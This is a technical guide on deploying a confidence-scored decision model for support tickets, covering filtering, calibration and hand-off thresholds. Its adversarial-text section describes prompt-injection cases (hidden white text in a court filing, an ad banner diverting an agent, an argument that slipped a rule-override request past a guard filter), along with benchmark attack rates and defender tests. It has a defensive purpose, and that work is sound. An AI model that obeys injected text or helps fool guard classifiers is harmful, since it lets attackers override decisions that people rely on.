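The danger is that a filter may also remove the fact that decides the answer. Suppose the program keeps only the lines that mention Marlow, and the full log contains this entry:

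| Day | Entry |
|---|---|
| 12 | Analytics withdrawn from all accounts |

The entry applies to Marlow but doesn't name it, so the filter deletes it. The model then answers "Analytics and Priority Support", which fits the filtered log but is wrong for the customer. It may assign that answer a very high confidence, because the filtered log contains no sign that a line is missing. The risk is especially high for questions with indirection. For example, a filter on "Marlow" keeps the line that puts the company on the Plus plan but drops the line that lists which team supports that plan.

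techtrenches.dev describes a real example from an open-source project that used Jev to choose which tools to show a language model. The filter cut the reported input tokens by 61%, but on tasks with several steps it dropped tools that were needed for a later step to work, and the language model stopped using tools it needed. In a later version, developers declared in advance which tools depend on which others. The system then chose an acceptable tool in all 39 clear cases, although its authors had tuned it repeatedly on the same cases.

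Whether a filter is worth using depends on how often it keeps everything the question needs. Call that share $r$. If accuracy is $a$ when all the deciding facts are there and $g$ when at least one is missing, overall accuracy after filtering is

$$A = r\,a + (1 - r)\,g$$

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on the full state, 98% on a filtered state with every fact it needs, and 25% when a needed fact is missing. To break even, the filter has to keep every needed fact in about 75% of cases. If it keeps each fact with a probability of 95%, independently, filtering raises accuracy to about 88% on questions that need three facts but lowers it to about 73% on questions that need eight.

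To measure $r$, the labellers mark the lines that decide each case, and code checks whether the filter keeps them. Some cases should have the deciding facts in unlikely places. For example, an email signature is usually irrelevant, but it may be the only place that shows the customer's country, which the refund rules may depend on.

If a filter often drops such lines, the team can add rules that always keep certain content, such as entries that apply to all accounts and any line that defines a plan named in the ticket. The program should also keep the full state so that it can run the same question on both versions and send the ticket to a person when the answers differ. This won't catch mistakes that occur with both versions.

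## Adversarial text

Adversarial text is written to get a particular verdict from the classifier, unlike a signature or an old email, which usually ends up in a ticket by accident. A customer might want "urgent" to jump the queue, and a fraudster might want "refund allowed".

When someone writes text to fool a classifier, average accuracy no longer predicts how often the model fails, because that person is looking for its errors. Suppose a model wrongly calls 2% of routine tickets urgent. If a customer can try 50 versions of a message, and each has an independent 2% chance of fooling the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%.

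Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, took questions that Jev 1.13 answered correctly and had a language model alter the text without changing the right answer. On a sample of 465 pairs of a question and an attack method, a single attempt flipped 13.1% of Jev's answers, while a search that used Jev's replies to improve later attempts flipped 43.2%. When the team repeated unaltered requests, only 0.17% of the answers were wrong.

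The search allowed at least 64 attempts per question. If each attempt had an independent 13.1% chance of success, the search would have flipped nearly every answer, so some answers must be much harder to flip than others. The rates also depend on the judgment of language models, which decided whether each altered text kept the right answer. For 586 of the 862 questions in the full benchmark, the answer counted as right is the one Jev itself gave consistently. Three other language-model agents agreed with nearly all of those labels.

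### Three ways to sway a verdict

A ticket can contain an instruction to the classifier to pick a particular label. A slight rewording can also change the label a ticket gets without changing its meaning. Or the ticket can be written to deceive any reader, like a phishing email that looks like a normal invoice.

A model that resists one of these may be helpless against another. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, tested Jev with both small edits and text addressed to the classifier. These are the shares of correct answers that at least one attempt flipped, for Choice questions:

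| Task | Small edits | Text addressed to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 73.5% | 2.0% |
| Is a text message spam? | 64.6% | 41.7% |
| Where should a customer's request go? | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Which tool fits a request? | 3.3% | 96.7% |

There are only 11 customer requests, so 36.4% is four of them. The last column includes text that the testers put in the question, which a customer normally can't change. The type of question also matters. Text addressed to the classifier flipped 2.0% of the answers about film reviews, but 57.1% when the team asked yes/no questions about the same reviews.

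### Text that addresses the classifier

Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, and people already try it on institutions. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes a man in Connecticut who filed a court motion in July 2026 containing white text on a white page that asked any AI model reviewing it to agree with him. The court didn't use AI to review filings, and the judge noticed the text on a printout. In Brazil, a labour court's AI system flagged a similar passage before the model processed it, and the court fined the two lawyers responsible about US$16,000.

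Models that write no text are also vulnerable. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« Sous le capot, ce sont des LLM »* that the security company HiddenLayer used an advertising banner to divert a browsing agent that relied on Jev.

The two benchmarks show that an attacker who keeps trying flips more answers. In Lan and colleagues' test, each of four fixed messages in the state flipped 15–32% of Jev's correct answers, and 46.3% flipped for at least one of the four. With the search that Hu and colleagues used, direct commands flipped 92.0%. The studies used different questions, so the search may not explain the whole increase. On the four fixed messages, other models ranged from 16.5% for Liquid D1 to 67.2% for OpenJev.

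Ordinary language models have the same weakness. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) added reassuring notes for AI reviewers to 100 known malicious or abusive scripts. In the worst case for one fast, low-cost model, detection fell from 90% to 67%. Cloudflare sells security services, and its report identifies the model only as "Non-frontier model 1".

Text can mislead a classifier without containing anything that looks like a command, so filtering out commands is not a sufficient defence. For example, a customer might argue that an engraved watch counts as an ordinary purchase because the engraving was free, even though the shop's rule doesn't mention the price of engraving. In Hu and colleagues' test, flawed arguments for a wrong answer flipped 77.2% of Jev's correct answers. When the researchers left out the 17 texts that matched a filter for command words,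 the rate was 77.6%.

Statements of what a third party wanted or believed flipped the classifier's answer in 57.5% of cases. These rates come from a search for the most effective wording, so ordinary complaints should cause far fewer errors, even at a support desk, where almost every message says what the customer wants.

The same team tried an argument on a working system, the open-source program Agentgateway, which screens requests to language models. Agentgateway can use Jev to score requests from 0 to 3, and it rejects those that reach 2. A well-known request to ignore all rules scored 2.5. When the team added an argument that the request was harmless, it scored below 1.9 in all three trials, and the gateway let it through. The team chose this single example from several versions, so it shows that the filter can fail but gives little evidence of how often.

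### Small rewordings

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish et al., 2024; published in *Expert Systems* in July 2025) tested whether replacing one word in a text changed the label a classifier gave it. The classifiers used BERT, an older type of language model trained separately for each task. The third column of the table gives the share of correctly classified texts for which one new word produced a wrong label.

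| Dataset | Accuracy on original texts | Fooled by one word | Fooled after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG (news topics) | 93.7% | 82.7% | 33.7% |
| MR (film reviews) | 87.7% | 93.5% | 61.8% |
| SST2 (positive or negative sentences) | 80.6% | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| HATE (hate speech) | 94.5% | 92.1% | 64.4% |

An altered text counted as a success only if an automatic measure rated it similar to the original. Human raters found that 87% of the altered news texts and 93% of the altered film reviews still deserved their original label. If those samples are representative, one word made the classifier give the wrong label to about 72% of the news texts and 87% of the film reviews.

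The paper covered by Chandler (2025) in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* reports that the most powerful 0.1% of words, or about 30 of 30,000, could change the label of as many as 38.7% of news texts and 49.4% of film reviews. Chandler instead reports that 0.1% of the vocabulary accounted for almost half of all label changes in some applications, but the paper's figures are shares of texts, not of label changes. The paper's count also ignored meaning, so it would include replacing "good" with "awful" in a film review. A tester can save time by trying the most powerful words first, but other words can also change labels. By the same count, 95% of all words could change the label of at least 6.5% of the news texts.

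Retraining on altered texts helped on all four datasets in the table and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 1.3 points, but it made no difference for film reviews on a smaller BERT model. However, users of a hosted decision model usually can't retrain it.

The one-word rates don't apply directly to decision models. Hu and colleagues found that synonyms flipped 9.1% of Jev's correct answers and paraphrases flipped 8.0%, even after a search. Changes to single characters flipped 24.1%.

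Lan and colleagues found a larger effect with more searching. Four ordinary paraphrases per film review flipped just 1.0% of Jev's answers, but 70.4% flipped under at least one of eight attack methods. The most effective method needed an average of 5,756 requests per text, over five times Hu and colleagues' limit. At 300 tokens each, those requests would cost about seven cents at Jev's launch price, so they aren't much of an obstacle.

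Some edits in these tests seem to fool the classifier but actually change the correct answer. Across all its tasks, *DecisionRobust* first reported that edits flipped 69.7% of Jev's correct answers. The rate fell to 36.6% when it counted only flips where two other language models gave the original answer to the altered text. This check removes edits that changed the correct answer, but it also removes edits that fooled the other models, so the true rate may lie between the two figures.

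Ordinary rewording seems to do little harm to most guard models. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They reworded the user's request but kept the action the same. As a control, they changed only the spacing in the request. Rewording in English changed general-purpose models' verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points more than changing the spacing did. Translation had a larger effect, especially for small models and rarer languages. For nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average excess over the control rose from 1.5 points for French to 4.4 for Amharic.

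However, the average can hide flips in the texts that matter most. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) sorted guard models' verdicts by confidence before paraphrasing the texts. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, paraphrasing changed the label for 0.25% of the texts confidently labelled safe and 50% of those confidently labelled unsafe. Rates such as 50% and 83.33% suggest that some groups were very small, so the exact figures mean little. But a guard that receives mostly safe texts could have a very low overall flip rate and still miss many reworded violations.

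### Deception aimed at the reader

Phishing emails imitate normal business mail, so they can mislead a classifier without mentioning it. The more convincing an email is to people, the fewer clues its text may give a model.

In October 2026, the email security company Abnormal published a test of 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails. The models included Jev, OpenAI's Decisions API and 34 open decision models. The company based the emails on difficult cases from its own work, including harmless messages that look like attacks. It compared how many attacks each model caught at 99% precision, meaning that 99 of every 100 flagged emails were attacks.

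At 99% precision, most models caught only a small fraction of the attacks, including every open model that the company had not retrained. The open Kev-4B caught 7%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its highest reasoning effort, caught 49.9%. Jev was the best calibrated model, but at this precision it was competitive only because of its price.

Here too, a good average didn't guarantee a good result at a particular threshold. GPT-6 Luna, prompted as a chat model with little reasoning, matched the Decisions API on a measure that averages over all thresholds but fell far behind it at 99% precision.

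Even 99% precision may be less impressive in a real inbox. If $R$ is the share of attacks that a model catches, $F$ the share of harmless emails it wrongly flags and $\pi$ the share of emails that are attacks, its precision $P$ follows from

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{R}{F} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The company calculated precision as if half of all emails were attacks, so 99% precision means that $R/F$ is 99. If only one email in 100 is an attack, the odds that an email removed at the same threshold is an attack are $99 \times 1/99 = 1$. Precision is then 50%, and half of the removed emails would be harmless. Real precision could be higher, because ordinary harmless mail is probably easier to recognise than the look-alikes in the test.

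Abnormal also has a stake in the results because it sells email protection and trained the top-scoring model, a version of Kev-4B that caught 65.5%. The 95% intervals for this model and Sonnet overlap widely (49.8–80.2% and 45.5–83.2%), so the ranking is uncertain. The emails are not public, and they may share patterns that real mail lacks. No attacker rewrote them after seeing a model's output, so the test doesn't measure resistance to attackers who revise an email until it gets through. The results are still consistent with Li and colleagues' phishing test, in which Jev missed many attacks.

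### What a fixed answer format prevents

A fixed list of answers protects against some attacks. In one of Mondaq's examples, researchers hid text in a document. The text made a legal assistant output a web address they chose, and a fake login screen appeared over the chat window. A decision model can't output a web address unless the caller lists it as an option.

But an attacker often doesn't need an answer outside the list. The developer controls the question and the options, while the attacker writes part of the state, which can still change the probabilities of the allowed options. If the options are "allow refund" and "refuse refund", a fraudster wants "allow refund", which is a valid answer. When Hu and colleagues used direct commands, Jev picked the exact answer the attacker wanted in 92.2% of cases.

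A verdict swayed by adversarial text can still have high confidence. In the same study, 58.7% of the attacked answers had a confidence of at least 0.8 on TypeSafe's scale, and 23.5% of those were wrong.

### A test for defenders

A support desk can measure much of this without learning to attack its own classifier. It can take about 200 held-out tickets that the model classifies correctly and write five rewordings of each. A language model can suggest the rewordings, but people should check that the meaning and the right answer are unchanged. Hu and colleagues' review rejected more than a quarter of their altered texts. Without the review, the success rate of one method, which added almost-correct options, would have been 38.4% instead of 8.3%.

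The report needs an average and a worst case per ticket. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if the model gets rewording $j$ of ticket $i$ wrong, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ tickets and $K$ rewordings of each,

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_{ij}, \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j w_{ij}$$

The worst case is the share of tickets for which at least one rewording fools the model. Two models with the same average can differ greatly on it, as in these invented results:

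| | Wrong answers to rewordings | Tickets with at least one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Model B | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |

Someone who can try all five rewordings succeeds on five times as many tickets with model A. Hu and colleagues' attacks had an average success rate of 46.3% on Jev, but for 91.5% of the questions, at least one method worked.

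Even when the worst-case rate is low, a classifier can have a serious problem with a few texts. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study, translating the requests into Turkish raised the share of safe actions that TS-Guard blocked by only 2.8 percentage points on average. For one request, the share of the agent's steps it blocked rose from 12% to 92%. The team should therefore read the worst tickets as well as count them.

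The worst-case rate rises with the number of rewordings, so the report has to state that number. More rewordings also give random variation more chances to produce an error. A fair control therefore sends each original ticket unchanged five times and counts the tickets with at least one wrong answer. When Lan and colleagues repeated unaltered requests eight times, most groups of tasks had rates of 0–4%, but one group of 30 cases reached 10%.

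The set also needs harmless text that mentions instructions. A customer might write, "The manual says to ignore all previous settings, and now the app crashes." This is still a technical problem, and a filter that blocks the word "ignore" would stop a genuine request for help. Some instructions should change the answer. A customer might also write, "Ignore my last message, the app works again," and a model that disregards this would leave a solved ticket open.

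Good results on this test don't show that a classifier is safe from a determined attacker. People wrote the rewordings in advance, while an attacker can keep searching for text that works and can practise on another model. The texts that Hu and colleagues found with Jev flipped 34.0–51.7% of the correct answers from eight open models without further searching. A classifier that controls payments needs a separate test by security specialists who can adapt their attacks.

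The desk should repeat its own test after every model update, because an update that improves one ability can worsen another. Injected commands succeeded 7.5 points more often against a version of the open model StartLux with added reasoning and further training than against the original. Abnormal's retraining greatly improved Kev-4B's detection of attacks, but the model's macro-F1 for naming the type of attack fell from 68 to 37. The desk should also retest when it changes a question, because results for one version don't apply exactly to another. When Lan and colleagues reused edits designed for Choice questions on the equivalent yes/no questions, the edits' success rate fell from 28.7% to 20.3%.

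## Which answers to accept and which to pass on

Production tickets are unlabelled, so the team can't see which answers are wrong. The program has to accept each answer or hand it off based on the confidence or other information about the ticket. A confidence threshold is useful only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

### Calibration, ranking and coverage

Suppose a model answers ten labelled tickets with these invented results:

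| Ticket | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Right? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The average confidence is 0.84, but only 7 of the 10 answers are right, so the model is overconfident by 14 points. Averages over all answers can hide gaps that cancel out. Researchers therefore usually sort the answers into bins by confidence and report the expected calibration error (ECE):

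$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_j) - \mathrm{conf}(B_j)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_j|$ the number in bin $j$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table contains 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 17, so the AUROC is 0.81. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help find errors, and below 0.5 the wrong answers tend to have the higher confidence.

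A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the opposite case. Jev's ECE was fairly high at 0.129, but handing off its least confident decisions worked well. Averaged over all coverage levels, the error rate among accepted decisions was 1.9%, compared with 14.5% for random hand-offs.

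For a threshold $\tau$, *GLiDE* (2026) defines coverage and the error rate among accepted answers, called selective risk, as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tau) = \frac{\text{accepted}}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{Risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{accepted and wrong}}{\text{accepted}}$$

At a threshold of 0.75, the model in the table has 70% coverage and a risk of 1/7, or 14%. At 0.90, coverage falls to 50% and the risk rises to 1/5, or 20%, because ticket E is still accepted. A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk, but not always.

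### Does confidence find the errors?

Yang and colleagues found that Jev's confidence separates its correct answers from its errors well, with an AUROC of 0.83 for questions about the final state of a log and 0.94 for the 738 real questions. The second figure may be too high because the team had removed the items with disputed labels, and Jev's answer differed from the label on most of those.

When the team added an outdated summary to the log, the AUROC fell to 0.53. On logs with two changes it was 0.26, so Jev was usually more confident when it followed the outdated summary than when it didn't. The open models had the same problem, and seven of the eleven models in this comparison scored below 0.5. A likely reason is that the wrong answer appears plainly in the summary, so the question looks like an easy lookup.

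False information sometimes lowers confidence. techtrenches.dev reports an evaluation in which a sentence falsely claiming that a support lead had already decided changed Jev's choice of team 65% of the time. Confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.62, so a threshold of 0.90 would probably have stopped many of these tickets. In the same evaluation, Jev judged whether logical formulas had a solution, which takes a long search. It answered "yes" to every formula, and its average probability differed by only 0.026 between sets where none had a solution and sets where all did, so no threshold could have helped.

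In ordinary use, the accuracy of high-confidence answers also depends on the kind of question. When Deußer and colleagues kept only the half of Jev's answers with the highest confidence, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% on Banking77 and from 73.9% to 86.9% on ANLI, which still leaves about one in eight of the accepted ANLI answers wrong.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, tested Jev 1.13 and 1.14 on 8,742 entries from 15 medical datasets, with tasks such as triage, diagnosis and finding errors in notes. They asked each question both as a Choice and as one yes/no question per option. In the yes/no format, they divided each option's probability of "yes" by the sum of those probabilities over all options. The table compares their results at a threshold of 0.90 with Chung and colleagues' results for Jev 1.13 on two theory-of-mind benchmarks.

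| Questions | Accepted at 0.90 | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ToMATO (theory of mind) | about 47% | 1.8% |
| Medical, one yes/no question per option | 19–25% | 3–10% |
| Medical, Choice | 40–42% | 20–21% |
| SimpleToM (theory of mind) | about 47% | 34.9% |

ToMATO and SimpleToM have the same coverage, but the error rate is almost twenty times as high on SimpleToM. A team that tracks only how many answers pass the threshold would miss this difference.

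In the medical results, most of the yes/no format's large advantage over Choice at this threshold comes from accepting fewer answers. When Du and colleagues accepted the top 25% of answers in both formats, accuracy was 90–92% with yes/no questions and 90% with Choice. At the top 5%, the yes/no format had a clearer advantage, with over 99% against 94–95%. In the Choice format, Jev 1.13 gave 1,819 answers a probability of exactly 1, so no threshold can separate the 102 wrong ones from the rest.

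For the open model D3-27B, the yes/no format made selection worse, lowering accuracy at 20% coverage from 97.9% to 91.5%. Each team therefore has to try both formats on its own model and question.

High overall accuracy among accepted answers can also come from a few easy tasks. In the yes/no format, two of the 15 datasets supplied 70–78% of the accepted medical answers, and two others supplied none. Similarly, a single accuracy figure for all of a support desk's questions could mostly reflect password resets.

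### An option for "not sure"

Instead of setting a threshold, a developer can add an option for uncertain cases. Yang and colleagues added one that sends the question to a stronger model, with an instruction to choose it when unsure. Jev chose it for 1.6% of the real questions. This caught only 3 of its 40 errors on those questions, and 3 of 145 on the logs. Passing on the same share of the real questions, but picking the answers Jev was least confident in, worked better. Accuracy on the rest was 95.5%, compared with 94.5% with the option.

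Du and colleagues got a similar result in medicine. Jev chose "abstain" for about 4.5% of the clinical questions, and accuracy on the rest was only 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than on the full set.

Jev seems much more cautious in a legal test. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used 5,314 passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case. The model has to choose the earlier court's holding from five candidates or answer that none applies. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct candidate with a similar holding from another case.

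| Model | Picked a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when one was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Perplexity's pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The results differ from those of the first two studies mainly because "none of these" is an answer about the text, which can be correct, while "not sure" is a statement about the model's own reliability. When Du and colleagues replaced the right answer with "none of the above", Jev picked that option about 66% of the time, close to the 70% implied by the legal test. But they offered the option only where it was correct, so their test couldn't detect false abstentions, which affected a quarter of the answerable passages in the legal test.

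The task matters too. With Jev 1.13 and sums, the rate of correct "None" answers was only 7%, as described earlier.

The legal study also reports AUROC values, 0.784 for Jev and 0.887 for pplx-decider, but they can't be compared with Yang and colleagues' 0.83 because Demir measures how well the probability of "none" separates passages with a correct holding from those without one, whether or not the model's final answer was right. The higher value for pplx-decider means its probabilities contain more information than its answers reflect. A caller could make it more cautious by choosing "none" at a lower probability.

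Training can improve a "not sure" option. Yang and colleagues split the training data in two, used a model trained on one half to answer the other, and marked the questions it got wrong as ones to hand off. On the real questions, Kev-4B then handed off 47% of its errors, up from 23%. But when the untrained model used a threshold to hand off the same share of questions, it was 1.5 points more accurate on the rest.

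The trained option did better when there were no labelled cases for the task. The researchers set a threshold on two of their three sources and applied it to the third. The models should then have passed on about 15% of the questions, but two Kev models passed on between 9% and 32%. Another model, JevK5-4B, passed on none, because its threshold was below 0.5 and the third source had only yes/no questions, where confidence can't fall below 0.5. Training barely helped with outdated summaries, though. It raised the share of those errors that the models passed on from 0% to only 3–9%.

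### What a probability of 0.9 means

Duan and colleagues tested Jev on questions whose probabilities are known exactly. One set of 100 questions gave only the counts of four possible labels and asked for the hidden label. Jev picked the most likely label every time but gave it a probability of 89.4%, when its true probability averaged 35.6%. Another 100 questions added a clue that changes the probabilities. Jev picked the most likely label on 67 of them, and its probability for that label was off by 28 percentage points on average.

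Yet Jev had an ECE of only 0.053 on the study's main benchmark, lower than any chat model's. The two results are compatible because most benchmark questions have one right answer that the text or general knowledge settles, so a high probability is often justified. The label counts give only the odds of each label. If someone drew a label at random from each set of counts, Jev's choice would be right about 36% of the time, at a stated confidence of 89%.

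A support desk should be careful with questions about the future, such as "Will this customer cancel within a month?", because the model may pick the more likely outcome but greatly overstate its probability.

The question's format also affects the probability a model reports. In an example from *Probability Contracts* (2026), the true probability of an event is 220/317, or about 0.69. Jev gives it 0.84 when the question is yes/no and 0.97 when it is a Choice with two options. A threshold of 0.90 would accept the second answer and pass on the first, although the evidence is the same.

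Choice probabilities are especially misleading when several options are right. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) describes a case in which Jev and two other decision models gave one correct passage more than 0.90 and another correct passage less than 0.10. If a customer reports both a crash and a double charge, a Choice among teams may hide one of the problems. With a separate yes/no question for each team, the teams' probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

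But yes/no questions need their own thresholds. Deußer and colleagues asked separately about each of 28 emotions, and Jev gave too many "yes" answers because it handled each question without the information that usually only one or two emotions apply. Its macro-F1 at the standard threshold of 0.5 was only 0.243.

Studies also disagree about whether decision models are better calibrated than ordinary language models. Duan and colleagues found that the best ones are. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found little difference. On six public datasets, the average ECE was 0.066 for Jev, 0.052 for an untrained Qwen3.6-27B and 0.077 for an untrained Gemma 4 31B. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies measured the probabilities. Duan and colleagues had the chat models write them out, while Geuter and colleagues read them from the network and then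 corrected them.

The correction, called temperature scaling, makes extreme probabilities milder. With a temperature $T$ above 1, each option's probability $p_k$ becomes

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Gemma was so overconfident on yes/no questions that the best temperature was 7.2, which lowers a confidence of 0.99 to about 0.65. The correction doesn't change how answers to a yes/no question rank by confidence, so a team that picks its threshold from its own labelled cases would accept the same answers with or without it. The team needs calibrated probabilities when its code uses the values themselves, for example to weigh costs or combine several checks.

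Software can also alter the probabilities before the caller sees them. The serving code that Geuter and colleagues released moves every yes/no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer, so a nearly even 0.55 becomes 0.801. A caller who passes on only answers with a confidence below 0.80 will therefore never pass on any. Plotting a few hundred returned probabilities before setting a threshold reveals this kind of gap in their values.

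### Rare events

Suppose 1% of messages contain a legal threat. A model catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 messages:

| | Legal threat | No legal threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| **Not flagged** | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or about 32%, are real. On a balanced set like the one in Abnormal's test, about 98% of alarms would be real.

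"No" answers are right 99.95% of the time, so the program could accept them and send all the alarms to a person, who would read 293 messages instead of 10,000. To make 90% of its alarms real without missing more threats, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, a twentieth of the current rate.

Probabilities are also affected. If $\pi$ is the share of threats in the set used for calibration and $\pi'$ the share in real traffic, the odds change by

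$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A well-calibrated score of 0.90 on the balanced set means the odds that a message is a threat are 9 to 1. If threats make up 1% of real traffic, the odds fall to 9 × 1/99, or a probability of about 8%. This calculation assumes that threats look the same in the balanced set as in real traffic, and that harmless messages do too. Choosing the threshold on a random sample of real traffic avoids this assumption, but the sample must be large to contain enough threats.

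### No errors in 454 cases

techtrenches.dev also reports a gate with a perfect score. An engineer ran Jev on 1,105 cases from InjecAgent, a test of malicious instructions hidden in the data that AI agents read. The gate accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.90. This covered 41.1% of the cases, or about 454, and all the accepted answers were right.

Dividing 3 by the number of cases, as before, gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.7% on the true error rate. A program that accepts 100,000 such answers could therefore accept up to about 660 wrong ones. The other 651 cases, more than half of the total, need a different solution.

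Even the 0.7% limit holds only if the engineer chose the threshold before seeing the results, and the blog doesn't explain the choice. Since 0.90 is a round number, the engineer may have chosen it beforehand, but if they tried several thresholds and reported one without errors, the true error rate could be higher. The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test, and an attacker can write different ones.

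A threshold can fail on new cases even when researchers choose it carefully. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) fixed a threshold of 0.70 in advance for the open model Laya, aiming for 10% errors among accepted answers. On held-out questions, 14% of the accepted answers were wrong. These questions were no harder, so the more likely cause is the flexible curve used to correct the probabilities, which can fit chance patterns in the calibration data. A simpler correction with a single temperature and a threshold of 0.75 gave an error rate of 9.4% on the calibration data and 10.0% on the held-out questions, but accepted 60% of the answers instead of 67%.

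### Where the other cases go

Passing only uncertain cases to a stronger model can match that model's accuracy at a lower cost. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Jev kept the cases where its confidence was at least 0.90 and passed the other 23% to GPT-6. Together they were right on 90.2% of 4,850 items, about the same as GPT-6 alone (90.0%), for a third of the cost.

The result was quite different for CLM, the open model that compares the state with each option by similarity. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), it agreed with a strong judge on only 34–66% of the items, and its threshold passed on 92–100% of them. Choosing the same number of cases at random worked about as well. This is a useful comparison for any team. If the small model has accuracy $a$, the strong one has accuracy $s$, and the program passes on a random share $h$, the expected accuracy is

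$$(1-h)\,a + h\,s$$

If the first model is 90% accurate and the strong model is 96% accurate, passing on a random 20% of answers gives 91.2% accuracy. If passing on the 20% with the lowest confidence does no better, the gain comes from using the strong model more often, and the confidence scores contribute nothing.

Some models can re-examine uncertain answers themselves. Geuter and colleagues let their trained Gemma model reason briefly when its confidence was low. Reasoning on 16.5% of the questions raised its score, which combines accuracy and calibration, from 89.0 to 92.5. Reasoning on half of them raised it to 94.1, but the average time per decision rose from 58 milliseconds to about two seconds. A fixed confidence threshold wastes some of this reasoning on questions that are inherently uncertain, such as the outcome of a fair coin toss.

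Agreement between two models can also help decide which answers to accept. On the legal passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of cases. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider gave the same one, wrong citations fell to 9.4%, all cases where both models chose the same wrong holding. However, the share of cases sent to a person even though the correct holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

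### Setting up the hand-off

**Decide how many errors are tolerable.** The limit should be separate for each kind of mistake. A ticket sent to the wrong team may cost ten minutes of work, while a wrongly approved refund costs money. If a wrong answer costs $C_e$ and a hand-off costs $C_r$, accepting an answer with probability $p$ is cheaper when

$$p > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) derives this threshold for calibrated probabilities. If a person needs one minute to read a ticket and ten to correct a mistake, the threshold is 0.90. If a mistake is as bad as losing 100 minutes, it is 0.99. Since the harm from a mistake differs by answer, "allow refund" and "refuse refund" can have different thresholds, but each then needs enough labelled cases of its own.

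**Choose the threshold on one sample.** Suppose the team tolerates 2% errors among accepted answers and has 1,000 labelled tickets with these invented results:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 820 | 18 | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.85 | 770 | 11 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.90 | 700 | 7 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 0.95 | 560 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.4% |

At a threshold of 0.85, the measured error rate is within the 2% budget, but the true rate could still be higher. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the lowest threshold whose upper limit on the error rate is within the budget, which here is 0.90. If no threshold qualifies, the program accepts no answers, and the team has to use a different model or leave the question to people.

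**The threshold needs confirming on another sample.** Trying four thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the team tests 0.90 once on fresh tickets. If 6 of 700 accepted answers are wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.7% and the threshold passes. Confirming a limit of 2% takes at least 150 accepted answers, even if none are wrong, and a limit of 0.5% takes about 600.

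**Some questions should go to a person regardless of confidence.** Code can send a ticket to a person when the customer has written since the summary was last updated, or when a refund request falls within a day or two of the time limit and the dates appear only in the message. It can do the same for questions that require combining several statements, if the model failed the test for that. The program should apply these rules before checking the confidence, because a wrong answer in these cases may well have a confidence of 0.99.

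Accepted answers need auditing because people who handle only the tickets the model passes on never see its confident mistakes. A monthly random sample of 300 accepted tickets, labelled by people who can't see the model's answers, would contain about three errors if the true error rate is 1%, and about fifteen if it is 5%. Refund decisions and other costly answers need their own samples, because a few hundred tickets drawn from all traffic may include very few of them.

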